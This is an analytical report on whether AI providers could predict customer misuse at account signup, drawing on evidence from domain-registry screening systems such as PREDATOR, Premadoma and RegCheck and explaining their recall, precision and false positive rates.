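# Can AI providers predict misuse at signup? Evidence from domain registration screening

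## What does signup screening try to predict?

A signup screen is any check that scores or sorts a new customer using only what the provider knows when the account opens. The operators of internet domain endings such as .eu and .nl have worked on such screens since at least 2016 to try to spot domain names that criminals will later use for phishing (fake sites that collect passwords and card numbers), spam or malware. Companies that sell access to advanced AI models face a similar decision when a new customer asks for an account.

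At signup, the company knows rather little about the customer. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists a name, contact details, a date of birth and payment information among the data collected by the maker of ChatGPT. The customer's browser and device add an internet (IP) address, a rough location and device identifiers. OpenAI also receives some information from security partners, and some users supply proof of age or identity. None of this describes how the customer uses the service, because they have not yet entered a prompt.

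AI companies do police accounts after signup. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detect and investigate suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. But staff can't detect misuse until there is some activity, so the user has usually had some help from the model before being banned.

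Banning an account also doesn't necessarily stop the person from using another one. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one such case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who return, but it learned about the person's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

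The case for acting early is easier to quantify for domains. In *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, Hao, Thomas and colleagues followed new .com names for five months in 2012. They also ran a spam trap, a mail server with no legitimate addresses, so all the mail it received was spam. More than 60% of the .com domains in that mail appeared on only one day. A blocklist (a published list of domains reported for abuse) that adds a domain the day after it first appears in spam is too late for most of those.

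*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a phishing-domain study coordinated by the internet naming body ICANN, found that the speed of takedown had little effect on how much abuse a registrar attracted. The researchers suggest that even a short-lived phishing site collects enough passwords to pay for itself. This is evidence that late enforcement is a weak deterrent, but it doesn't show that registrars can predict abuse at signup.

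### How people buy a domain and how they open an AI account

The buyer of a domain, called the registrant, picks an available name and pays a registrar, a company such as GoDaddy that sells domain names. The registrar passes the order to the registry, which runs the top-level domain (TLD), the ending of the name. Verisign runs .com, and SIDN runs .nl. The registry enters the name in its database and publishes it to the nameservers, the machines that browsers and mail programs consult to find a site.

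Hao and colleagues write that all this happens in real time, with only a short interval between the order and a working name. A registry that wants to screen a name before it can be used has to do so in that interval or hold the name back. Nosyk and colleagues list .eu, .nl and .be among the domain endings whose registries use machine learning to flag suspicious names at this stage.

Registrars know more about the buyer than registries do, because they take the payment. A registry sees the domain name, the registration time, the registrar and the nameservers, and in some TLDs the contact details the registrant entered. For .com in 2012, Hao and colleagues generally could not see who the registrant was, partly because many registrars sell a service that masks the registrant's identity. The DNS Abuse Institute, a project of the registry that runs .org, reports in its *Survey of ML Approaches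 to Preventing Abuse* that registrars have far more useful data, especially about the transaction. But the prediction systems in that survey come from national registries, which the institute considers more willing to share their work. Most of the public evidence on registration-time prediction therefore comes from registries, which have less information about the customer.

An AI account can reach a customer by three routes, and the view differs on each.

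Consumers sign up for Claude directly with Anthropic. Every new user must enter a code sent by text message, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. The company refuses internet-based phone numbers and numbers already tied to another account. It asks for an identity document only in some cases, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic also handles the conversations once the account is open, so it can still use what the user does to correct a poor guess at signup.

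On the developer route, a business or programmer uses an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, to build the model into a product. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that OpenAI asks some organisations on this route for a government identity document. The people who use the product may have no account with OpenAI, so screening at signup applies to the developer even though the misuse may come from one of the developer's customers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send a scrambled identifier for each end user. It also advises developers to make their users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

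Cloud companies also resell models. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer needs an AWS account and a payment method. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time users of Anthropic's models also fill out a form with fields for company name, website, industry, intended use and whether the users are inside or outside the company. A student can give a GitHub profile instead of a company site. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, and doesn't require it on one of its connection points. The immediate access suggests that the form serves more to record customers' answers than to screen them.

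AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share any inputs and outputs it retains for abuse checks with the outside companies whose models it sells. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model there. After signup, the model's developer is therefore less able to check for misuse than a registry, which can look up what a suspicious domain is doing.

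### False identity, known abuser, harmful intent

A flag at signup can mean that the identity is false, that the account belongs to a known abuser, or that a new customer intends harm. Each of these predictions needs different evidence.

A false identity is the easiest thing to test for, because the provider can check a document, phone number or postal address right away. In three malicious campaigns at .eu, attackers gave street addresses that do not exist in the country they had entered, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues review. But many honest people hide or mistype their details, and a criminal can use a real name or steal one. Confirming someone's identity with a passport also doesn't show what they plan to do.

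Providers can recognise a known abuser by matching accounts against records of those they have banned, looking for the same phone number, payment card, device or pattern of behaviour. Anthropic's refusal of reused phone numbers is a simple example, and the OpenAI system that missed the second Tumbler Ridge account was a more ambitious one. Matching can work well against people who return carelessly, but it can't identify first-time abusers because they have no banned account to match.

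The remaining case is a customer who gives a genuine name, has no record and plans to do harm. The provider would have to predict this customer's conduct from data that has very little to do with conduct. Domain registries have one advantage, because the requested name can itself be a clue. A new name that combines a bank's brand with the word "login" is suspicious before anyone has built a site on it. An email address and a card number give no comparable clue about what someone will ask an AI model. The closest equivalent is probably the intended-use field on the AWS form, which applicants fill in themselves.

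The DNS Abuse Institute groups domain screening methods by what they check. Some check whether a registration is part of an abusive bulk purchase (one actor registering many domains in a short time), some whether the name has features common in abusive names, and some whether the registrant's details are correct. Two of the best-documented systems, PREDATOR and the .eu registry's Premadoma, mainly target bulk purchases.

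They can do so because domain abuse comes in clusters. Nosyk and colleagues cite a study of .eu in which 20 campaigns accounted for 80% of malicious registrations, and another in which spammers had registered 80% of their domains in groups. In a third, researchers used shared registration patterns to infer more bad domains from a small known set, and 73% of the inferred domains eventually appeared on blocklists.

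Researchers usually train domain screening systems to predict whether a name will later appear on a blocklist. In practice, the systems mostly predict that a registration belongs to a known abuser, or at least to a campaign that resembles earlier ones. False registrant details serve as a supporting clue. Because much of the systems' success depends on abusers repeating earlier behavior, accurate predictions are only weak evidence that anyone can infer a newcomer's intentions.

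### How to score a screen

Suppose 10 of 1,000 new registrations are malicious. That is about the rate Hao and colleagues found for .com, where 134,455 of 12,824,401 new names were spammer domains. Suppose also that a screen flags 15 of the 1,000. The screen's results are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 6 | 4 | 10 |
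| Benign | 9 | 981 | 990 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all registrations that are malicious: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious registrations that the screen flags: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged registrations that are malicious: 6 of 15, or 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign registrations that the screen flags: 9 of 990, or about 0.9%.

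The last two figures are based on the same nine mistakes. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 1% even if most of the customers it flags are honest. This can happen because the base rate is low, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. Accuracy is even less informative, since a screen that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time.

All four measures depend on ground truth, the labels that mark each case as malicious or benign. For domains, the labels usually come from blocklists, which are incomplete. Hao and colleagues call theirs "partial ground truth", and their counts show that each of their sources misses some malicious names. The base rate per 1,000 new names would be about 1.6 using only their spam trap, about 4 using only the blocklist URIBL, and about 9 using only another blocklist, SURBL, compared with 10 using the sources combined. A name that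 is on no list is counted as benign even if it is malicious.

The labels can also be circular. Hao and colleagues left out a third blocklist, from the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, after confirming that Spamhaus based its entries partly on registration data. Predictions from registration data would have looked accurate against that list partly because both used the same kind of data.

Blocklists also mix domains that criminals registered with honest sites that criminals broke into, and no screen at registration could have caught the break-ins. To exclude hijacked domains, Nosyk and colleagues started with 108,000 domains from phishing lists and kept only those that were less than 90 days old when listed, were later taken out of service at the domain level, and passed some other filters. This left 28,000 domains, though the strict rules probably dropped some malicious registrations too.

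Predicting misuse at signup is harder for AI providers because their nearest equivalent to a blocklist is their own record of bans, which covers only the misuse they detected. A screen trained on that record would learn to find the kind of customer the provider already catches.

### Why compare the two at all

Domains and AI accounts are both cheap and sold remotely to strangers. The seller has little data about the buyer, and any harm comes later. A small fraction of new domain registrations are abusive, and the same is presumably true of new AI accounts. Registries have also published how their screening systems performed, so the comparison can draw on those results.

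The main difference is how many accounts an abuser needs. Nosyk and colleagues write that attackers have a "constant need" for single-use names, because a domain loses its value once it appears on blocklists. This need leads to the bulk purchases that the registries' systems look for.

Some AI misuse follows the same pattern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 each on average. Anyone who needs that much output without the provider noticing needs many accounts, and accounts opened by the same actor may share traces.

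Someone who wants help with a single serious crime may need only one account. They can still use the model's answers after a ban, whereas a domain abuser has to replace a blocked domain. A single account opened with a real name and an ordinary card isn't part of a batch and doesn't match an earlier ban. If most serious misuse comes from accounts like that, the signal that domain registries rely on most will be missing when AI companies screen signups.

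## How do domain registries spot a suspicious registration?

Registries can predict some abuse because abusers register many domains in similar ways. In 2010, Felegyhazi, Kreibich and Paxson started with a small set of known malicious domains and looked for others with the same nameservers and registration dates. Each known domain led to between 3.5 and 15 new ones on average, according to the survey *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020). As mentioned earlier, 73% of the domains they inferred to be malicious eventually reached a blocklist.

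A registry can't use this method until it knows of a bad domain, and by then an attack has usually begun. Later systems are designed to detect the buying pattern or match a buyer to earlier attacks.

### Evidence of bulk buying

Hao and colleagues couldn't identify most buyers in their 2012 .com data, so they grouped the domains that one registrar added within the same five minutes. Half of the spammer domains were in groups of ten or more, and over 10% were in groups of more than 200. Only 20% had no other spammer domain in their group.

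The researchers suggest that spammers buy this way for convenience, for registrars' bulk discounts, or because a stolen credit card only works until someone notices. If stolen cards explain much of the pattern, part of it is payment fraud, which the company taking the payment can check for directly.

Spammers also favoured a few registrars. Ten sold about 70% of the spammer domains but only about 20% of all new domains. One of them, Moniker, sold 19% of the spammer domains and less than 1% of all new domains. It let customers register up to 500 domains at a time.

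A registry that sees the registrant's contact details can also link registrations made months apart. *Exploring the Ecosystem of Malicious Domain Registrations in the .eu TLD* (Vissers et al., 2017) did this with 14 months of data to find the 20 campaigns, mentioned earlier, behind 80.04% of malicious .eu registrations. In one of these campaigns, described in *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the .eu TLD* (Desmet, 2019), the attackers used different combinations of two email accounts, three phone numbers and four street addresses for eight months, and 1,275 of their domains ended up on blocklists.

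The other campaign was harder to spot. The attackers used software to generate 98 fake registrants, so contact details linked few of the domains to each other. But they built the domain names from two or three Dutch words, reused those words across the fake identities, and bought the domains in batches of 8, 16, 24 or 32.

The 80% figure relies on hindsight. The researchers started with domains already on blocklists and looked for common features in more than a year of data. A registry has to link a new domain to a campaign while the campaign is still running, and it has no earlier domains from that campaign to compare the first one with.

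### How PREDATOR recognises a batch

Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), in *PREDATOR*, describe a system that scores new .com and .net names from registration data alone. Hao (2014), in *Early Detection of Spam-Related Activity*, a doctoral thesis, explains its workings in detail for .com. That version uses 22 features, or measurable properties of a registration:

- **Domain profile (13 features).** These cover the registrar, the nameservers and the networks they sit on, the hour and weekday, and the number of years the buyer paid for. The rest describe the name: its length, its three-character sequences, any digits or hyphens, the longest English word in it, and how closely it resembles known bad names.
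- **Life cycle (4 features).** These record whether the name is brand new or someone owned it before, how long it lay unused, which registrar last sold it, and whether the same registrar is selling it again.
- **Batch correlation (5 features).** These compare the name with everything else the registrar added in the same five minutes.

None of the system's 22 features identifies the registrant, so it has to infer bulk purchases from batches of names registered at the same moment. A batch may also include names bought by unrelated customers.

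It then has to decide whether a batch is unusually large. A fixed cutoff won't work, because 40 names in five minutes may be routine for a big registrar and extraordinary for a small one. Hao instead models each registrar's normal trade. If N customers arrive in a five-minute window and customer i buys Xᵢ names, the total is:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Both N and the Xᵢ follow Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts of independent events. The averages then follow from the mean and variance of the totals:

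- names per customer = Var(Y) / E(Y) − 1
- customers per window = E(Y) / names per customer

As an invented example, suppose a registrar adds 4 names per window on average, with a variance of 12. Under the model, the average customer then buys 12/4 − 1 = 2 names, and 4/2 = 2 customers arrive per window. The probability of 40 names in one window is less than one in a million. PREDATOR uses this kind of probability as a feature. Hao fits the model separately for each hour of the day. To avoid counting spammers' purchases as normal trade, Hao also excludes the windows with the most names when this improves the fit.

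The other batch features measure how similar the names are and how many of them had previous owners. One day in March 2012, Moniker added 126 names between 1:10 and 1:15 p.m., and 125 of them were spammer domains. Many were near copies of each other, such as askhomelender, askhomelenders and asklenderhome. Blocklists took 12, 6 and 92 days to list those three. A registry that judged the batch as a whole could have acted on all of them the same afternoon.

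Most signals are much weaker than this. A re-registered name, meaning one that had expired and gone unused for a while, had a 1.34% chance of being a spammer domain. The chance rose to 7.7% if the name had expired within the previous three months and was registered in an unusually large batch. Some plausible signals were nearly useless. For example, among brand-new names in large batches, 84% of the spammers' names contained an English word, compared with 82% of the others.

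PREDATOR therefore needs a classifier, an algorithm that combines the features into one judgement. Hao chose a type called a Convex Polytope Machine. It calculates several weighted sums of the features, each with its own set of weights, and keeps the highest:

f(x) = max (w₁·x, w₂·x, …, w_K·x)

Here x is the list of feature values for one registration, and each w is a set of weights. Several sets of weights can fit different kinds of spammers, while a single set would have to fit them all to one profile. For example, one set might fit people who buy up expired names and another might fit people who invent new ones. A registration looks suspicious if it matches either.

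Hao set the weights using names labeled malicious or benign. About 2% of the .com names were labeled malicious because they appeared on a blocklist or in the spam trap. About 4% were labeled benign because SiteAdvisor, McAfee's website-rating service, rated them safe. The other 94% had no label. The names SiteAdvisor had rated may well have been more established than a typical new site, and so easier to distinguish from spam.

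Hao also used the Spamhaus list, which the earlier .com study had excluded as circular. The results were similar when Hao used labels from each source alone, so the circularity probably doesn't explain them.

The system trains on 35 days of registrations, waits a day for the blocklists to be updated, scores the next seven days of registrations and then trains again. The published version caught 70% of malicious domains at a false positive rate of 0.35%. In Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016), Nick Feamster, one of the designers, suggests that a registrar could respond to a warning by delaying the sale and checking further.

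### Matching a buyer to earlier campaigns

The .eu registry, EURid, sees registrants' contact details, so it can look for returning buyers as well as suspicious batches. Spooren, Vissers and colleagues (2019) built Premadoma to do this. According to Desmet, the system trains daily on earlier registrations and combines two approaches.

The first looks for registrations that resemble earlier malicious ones. It compares them on 14 features, nine of which describe the registrant, such as name, street address, email address and phone number. For text, the distance between two entries is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. A street name with one letter changed is therefore still a close match. The total distance between two registrations is a weighted sum:

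d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₄d₁₄

In the original design, features that better separate malicious registrations from benign ones get more weight. The algorithm then merges the closest registrations into clusters, up to a maximum distance. A new registration that is close enough to a malicious cluster counts as suspicious.

The second approach scores the registrar, nameservers, email provider and phone number that the buyer uses, which Desmet calls facilitators. Each facilitator's score is the percentage of its registrations that turned out to be malicious, measured over the past 15, 30 and 60 days and over its whole history. This can catch an attacker who invents a new identity but keeps using the same services. Premadoma combines the models' predictions by majority vote.

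Late and missing labels make training harder. Only 73% of the domains that reach a blocklist do so within five days of registration, so a new domain that looks benign may not be listed yet. The researchers therefore drop apparently benign registrations from the last five days from the training data. They also drop some older ones if the registrant has a bad enough reputation score, on the assumption that the blocklists missed them. This probably removes many hidden abusers, but it may also remove honest customers who use the same services as abusers, and those are the customers it is most important to train the model not to flag.

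### Five assumptions about malicious registrants

DNS Belgium, which runs .be, built its classifier around explicit assumptions. Robberechts (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration*, lists five:

1. **They reuse contact details.** The registry keeps a list of names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers from reported registrations. It found a match for 45% of malicious registrations and 12% of benign ones.
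2. **They give fake contact details.** The system looks for placeholder names such as John Smith, for contradictions such as Brussels with France as the country, and for companies missing from the Belgian business register.
3. **They reuse infrastructure.** Most malicious registrations come through a small group of registrars.
4. **They reuse domains.** Of malicious registrations, 45% involved an expired domain, compared with 24% of benign ones.
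5. **They choose similar names.** The system scores four-letter fragments that are unusually common in recent malicious names. The fragment "caix", from imitations of the Spanish bank CaixaBank, scores highest among the published examples.

Reused contact details are a useful clue because a match is almost four times as common among malicious registrations as among benign ones. But so few registrations are malicious that most matches would still be benign. Some of the 12% of registrations labeled benign that had a match may also be malicious ones the registry missed. Robberechts shows a group of 244 registrations by one registrant in which some were labeled as having bad contact data and others with the same details were not.

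The third assumption creates a statistical problem. If a registrar has sold two domains this month and one was malicious, its abuse rate is 50%, but this tells the registry very little. Robberechts corrects for this by pulling each registrar's rate towards the average:

r = (n·x + m·w) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of domains the registrar sold in the period, x is the share of them that were malicious, and w is the average share across registrars. The constant m sets how much evidence a registrar needs before its own record outweighs the average. In this invented example, w is 2% and m is 100:

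| | Small registrar | Large registrar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domains sold (n) | 5 | 2,000 |
| Malicious domains | 2 | 200 |
| Raw abuse rate (x) | 40% | 10% |
| Calculation | (5 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.02) / 105 | (2,000 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.02) / 2,100 |
| Smoothed score (r) | 3.8% | 9.6% |

The small registrar's raw rate is four times the large one's, but after smoothing, the large one ranks as riskier because there is far more evidence against it. DNS Belgium calculates these scores over the past 7 and 30 days, so a registrar's record can recover quickly.

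The correction would understate the risk from a small registrar that works for spammers until the registrar had sold enough names to outweigh the smoothing. Hao and colleagues describe one registrar, ABSystems, as effectively a division of a large spamming operation.

The classifier first tests for a false identity by estimating whether the contact details are bad. It then estimates whether the registration needs attention for any reason.

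### Scores that staff can explain

The Dutch registry, SIDN, has used its RegCheck system since August 2022. SIDN's *Privacy Policy Registration Checker (RegCheck)* (2025) states that the system relies only on data available at registration, such as the domain name and the registrant's postal address. In APNIC's *Assessing the risk of new .nl registrations using RegCheck* (2023), SIDN's engineers explain that they didn't simply adopt Premadoma because it focuses on large campaigns, and SIDN also wanted to catch a scammer who registers a single suspicious name.

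RegCheck checks each registration for eleven risk factors, including suspicious character combinations and inconsistent registrant details. SIDN keeps the full list private, but SIDN Labs' *Feasibility study of automated detection of malicious .nl registrations* describes an earlier SIDN scoring system. That system added points for registrations made outside Dutch daytime hours and for domain names that contained the name of the Dutch national login system.

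SIDN combines the factors with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability p of abuse from a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Each x is a risk factor and each b is its weight. A factor with a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of abuse when it is present, whatever the other factors are. Staff can therefore see how much each factor contributed to a score.

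This was the main reason for the choice. SIDN may ask flagged registrants to prove their identity, and it wants to be able to justify every request, according to SIDN Labs' *DNS Belgium and SIDN collaborate on ML project*. SIDN rejected neural networks as too opaque. Premadoma's designers also chose simple methods, because EURid's lawyers need to know why the system blocked a registration.

A score that can be explained can still be wrong, though. The explanation also mainly helps the registry's own staff. SIDN hides the risk factors to stop attackers working around them, so it can't easily show a flagged customer the full reasoning.

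SIDN used logistic regression to set the weights from data. Its engineers compared this with a version in which experts chose the weights, and the experts' version caught only about a fifth as many malicious registrations. Analysts could check about ten registrants a day on top of their other work, so the engineers set the threshold to flag about that many a day.

DNS Belgium has screened .be registrations since March 2024 with a version of RegCheck that it developed with SIDN. This replaced a system in which staff gave each rule a weight of 1 to 3 and added up the points. Maarten Bosteels, the registry's head of research, explains in DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025) that most of the old rules remain as features, but the new model evaluates them in combination. The same clue can therefore count for more in one registration than in another.

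Once a screen like this is running, it affects its own training data. DNS Belgium holds back suspicious names until the registrant passes an identity check, so it never learns what many of them would have been used for. It now also trains its model on names that have waited more than 120 days for verification. Criminals may well abandon a purchase at that point, but so may honest people who find the check intrusive or lose interest. If the model is trained to treat all of these registrations as bad, it will flag more customers like the honest ones who gave up.

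### Finding batches in public data

Premadoma and RegCheck depend on contact details that outsiders usually can't see. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN tested how much they could learn without those details. They analysed 16.6 million names registered in the first three months of 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .shop, using only each name's text, registrar, nameservers and registration time.

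The researchers' method first groups domain names that share a registrar and nameservers. Within each group, it puts names in the same batch if each was registered within five seconds of the one before. The researchers kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 names with similar or unusual text patterns. They checked a sample against one registrar's account records and found that in every batch of ten or more, all the names belonged to one account holder.

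Public data can therefore identify a bulk buyer quite reliably, but it is much less useful for telling whether the buyer is malicious. The filtered batches contained 16% of all new names, 45.7% of spam domains and 24.2% of phishing domains. They contained 14.3% of domains used to control networks of hacked computers, slightly below the 16% for all new names, though there were few such domains. The researchers suggest that attackers may register their more valuable domains outside batches so as not to lose them.

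Honest customers also commonly buy domains in bulk. Companies register variations of their brand so that impostors can't, and advertising networks use many domains. At some registrars, more than half of the names came in batches but fewer than 1% had abuse reports.

Cheadle and colleagues also updated the idea from 2010 by treating every name in a batch as suspect if at least one was on a blocklist. This added 289,000 names to an initial 79,000. About 23,000 of the added names (8%) later appeared on a blocklist. The 2010 study found 73%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the methods and blocklists differ and Cheadle and colleagues followed the names for only a few months. A manual check of a sample found no false positive batches. Still, the only evidence against most of the added names is that another name in their batch was on a blocklist, and the researchers recommend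 requiring more evidence before anyone acts on such a list.

### Which signals exist at an AI signup?

An AI company that sells directly to customers has some advantages over a registry, including the device and payment data described earlier. It could probably use that data, along with addresses, to link accounts from a bulk signup more reliably than PREDATOR could link .com names. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Best Practice* guide encourages retail registrars to use their existing payment-fraud tools against domain abuse, and an AI company could use its own against misuse.

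The table below pairs the registries' signals with their nearest equivalents at AI account signup. The pairings are analogies, so a provider would have to test each one on its own customers. The close matches mostly help to find bulk buyers, returning abusers and people who give false details. They don't replace the domain name, which can reveal even a first-time abuser.

| Signal at domain registration | Nearest equivalent at an AI signup | Match |
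| --- | --- | --- |
| Many names from one registrar within minutes | Many accounts from one device or network within minutes | Close, but only for bulk signups |
| Contact details seen in earlier abuse | Phone number, email address or card linked to a banned account | Close |
| False or inconsistent contact details | Failed phone or identity check, or a card from a different country than the internet address | Close |
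| Abuse rate of the email provider | Share of accounts with that email provider that the company has banned | Close |
| Abuse rate of the nameservers and their networks | Ban rate for the network the customer signs up from | Partial: many honest customers may share a network |
| Abuse rate of the registrar | Ban rate for the cloud platform or reseller | Partial: consumers often sign up directly |
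| Similar names within a batch | Similar email addresses or company names across new accounts | Partial |
| Time of registration | Time of signup | Partial: customers live in many time zones |
| Number of years paid for | Choice of a free, monthly or annual plan | Partial |
| Words and letter patterns in the domain name | None; the intended-use field on the AWS form comes nearest | None |
| Reuse of an expired domain | None; a new account has no previous owner | None |

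## How accurate have registration-time predictions been?

In the best tests on past data, registration screens found about two-thirds of malicious domains and flagged fewer than 1 in 200 legitimate ones. Detection rates at working registries vary far more, from 86% of malicious domains at .eu to 9% at .nl. The two registries faced different kinds of abuse and counted it differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

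### Tests on past registrations

Hao and colleagues tested PREDATOR on five months of .com and .net registration logs and found a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.35%. If about 1% of new names were malicious, as in the earlier .com study, roughly two-thirds of the flagged names would have been malicious. The predictions typically came days or weeks before the names appeared on blocklists.

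Nobody acted on PREDATOR's predictions during the test, so the spammers kept operating and blocklists could still detect them. The false positive rate is less certain. If the published test took its benign examples from McAfee's ratings, as the thesis did, the rate for ordinary new domain names could be higher than 0.35%.

Premadoma's designers used 824,121 .eu registrations from April 2015 to May 2016, of which 20,870 (2.5%) ended up on at least one of three blocklists: Spamhaus, SURBL and Google Safe Browsing. They tuned the system on June 2015 and tested it on the following 11 months, training a new model every day. Desmet reports a recall of 66.23%, a precision of 84.57% and a false positive rate of 0.30%. For every 100 blocklisted registrations, Premadoma flagged 66, plus about 12 that were on none of the three lists. Using the Spamhaus list may have slightly inflated these results because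 of the circularity described earlier.

Premadoma did better on the 20 large campaigns described earlier. It predicted 17 of them well, with a recall of 76.68% and a precision of 87.20% on campaign registrations. Its recall on other malicious names must have been lower. It found roughly a quarter of them if campaigns made up 80% of malicious names in the test months, as they did over the whole period. This lower recall matters for AI signups because an abuser may open just one account.

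### Premadoma in daily use

When Premadoma ran at the .eu registry between July 2017 and December 2018, its recall rose to 85.51%. Its precision fell to 72.04%, and its false positive rate rose almost tenfold to 2.86%, or about 1 in 35 benign registrations.

These three figures imply that about 8% of registrations in the period ended up on a blocklist, three times the earlier share. Desmet points to some very big campaigns between October 2017 and March 2018. Big campaigns are the easiest to recognise, so they would have raised recall.

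Desmet also notes that the ground truth was incomplete. Some of the extra false positives may therefore be malicious names that the blocklists missed, but others may belong to honest customers, and the totals don't show how many there are of each.

### One set of flags, two scores

SIDN's tests of RegCheck on .nl names gave much lower scores. In *RegCheck*, van den Hout (2023) reports that the system had a recall of 48% and a precision of 22% on historical data from August to November 2022. The version in which experts chose the weights had a recall of 9% and a precision of 0.55%, so fewer than 1 in 180 of its flags were correct.

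SIDN then ran the better version on about 43,000 new registrations between 17 November and 8 December 2022. RegCheck flagged 181 of them, of which 38 (21%) were malicious, so precision held up on new data. The trial couldn't measure recall, which would have required finding the malicious names among the other 42,800 or so.

A longer evaluation covers February to June 2023. In a second talk that year, van den Hout compared RegCheck's flags with reports from Netcraft, a commercial source of abuse reports:

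| | Reported by Netcraft | Not reported | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by RegCheck | 46 | 2,247 | 2,293 |
| Not flagged | 442 | 369,279 | 369,721 |
| Total | 488 | 371,526 | 372,014 |

The scores follow from the counts:

- Recall is 46 / 488, or about 9%.
- Precision is 46 / 2,293, or about 2%.
- The false positive rate is 2,247 / 371,526, or about 0.6%.

RegCheck's screening looks like a failure, though not a complete one, because a flagged name was still about 15 times as likely as the average name to appear in Netcraft's reports. Limited staff time doesn't explain the low recall. RegCheck flagged about 15 names a day and Netcraft reported only about three, so a perfect screen could have caught them all without flagging more names.

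SIDN's analysts also reviewed 2,083 of the flagged registrations and judged 425 of them high-risk. Precision by that standard was 20%, ten times the Netcraft figure, for nearly the same set of flags.

The difference arises mainly because the two labels measure different things. Netcraft's reports cover abuse that someone noticed, while the analysts judged whether a registration looked risky. A customer who enters a nonsense name and a foreign street address can look very risky without ever attacking anyone, and a careful phisher can look safe by entering plausible details. Van den Hout advises other teams to agree at the start whether they are looking for likely abuse or invalid contact details, and to check that everyone labels cases the same way.

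Netcraft also probably misses a lot. In an earlier evaluation by SIDN Labs (2022), support staff judged 48 of 968 randomly chosen registrations (5%) malicious. Netcraft reports only about 0.15% of new .nl names within 30 days. Either Netcraft misses most malicious names, or the support staff were much quicker to call a name malicious, or both.

Under the analysts' standard, RegCheck's precision looks better but its recall looks worse. If 5% of the 372,014 registrations were malicious, the 425 that analysts confirmed would be about 2% of roughly 18,600 malicious registrations. This estimate is weak evidence because it combines labels from different years and possibly different standards. Still, the higher precision figure doesn't show that RegCheck finds most abuse.

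Two other things may have widened the gap. The analysts knew that RegCheck had flagged every name they were reviewing, which could have made them more suspicious. SIDN also acted on the flags, opening identity checks on at least 1,100 domains from January 2023, and Netcraft could not have reported any attacks that those checks prevented.

### What "59% false positives" means

Robberechts tested DNS Belgium's classifier on .be registrations from January 2021 to March 2022, always training it on earlier names and testing it on later ones. The part that looks for bad contact details could find 38% of the registrations that had them, with "59% false positives".

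The 59% false positive figure only makes sense as a share of the flagged registrations, which means precision was about 41%. Robberechts' chart of precision against recall supports that reading. If the classifier had instead flagged 59% of legitimate registrations, it would have been worse than chance, because flagging 59% of all registrations at random would find 59% of the bad ones. Since 2.6% of all registrations had the bad-details label, the false positive rate in the usual sense was about 1.4%.

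Robberechts concludes that the classifier is significantly more accurate than the registry's old rules but not accurate enough to fully automate registrant verification. At this setting, a fully automatic system would send more than half of its identity requests to people whose details were not labelled bad.

The 38% also isn't a recall for abuse, because this part of the classifier is supposed to find registrations with bad contact details, and more than a third of those had no malicious label. DNS Belgium labeled 27,836 registrations as having bad contact details but only 17,706 as malicious, all of which also had bad details.

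### The results side by side

Figures marked "about" in this table come from arithmetic on the published numbers. A dash means that the published numbers don't allow a calculation.

| Test | Period | Counted as malicious | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREDATOR, past data | Five months | Names on blocklists or in a spam trap | 70% | about 67%, at a 1% base rate | 0.35% |
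| Premadoma, past data | Jul 2015 – May 2016 | Names on blocklists | 66.23% | 84.57% | 0.30% |
| Premadoma, in use | Jul 2017 – Dec 2018 | Names on blocklists | 85.51% | 72.04% | 2.86% |
| DNS Belgium classifier, past data | Jan 2021 – Mar 2022 | Bad contact details | 38% | about 41% | about 1.4% |
| RegCheck, past data | Aug – Nov 2022 | SIDN's historical labels | 48% | 22% | – |
| RegCheck, in use | Nov – Dec 2022 | Flags found correct | – | 21% | about 0.3% |
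| RegCheck, in use | Feb – Jun 2023 | Names reported by Netcraft | about 9% | about 2% | about 0.6% |
| RegCheck, in use | Feb – Jun 2023 | Names analysts judged high-risk | – | about 20% | – |

Ranking the systems from this table would be a mistake because RegCheck's precision changes tenfold when the labels change, which is more than the difference between most of the systems.

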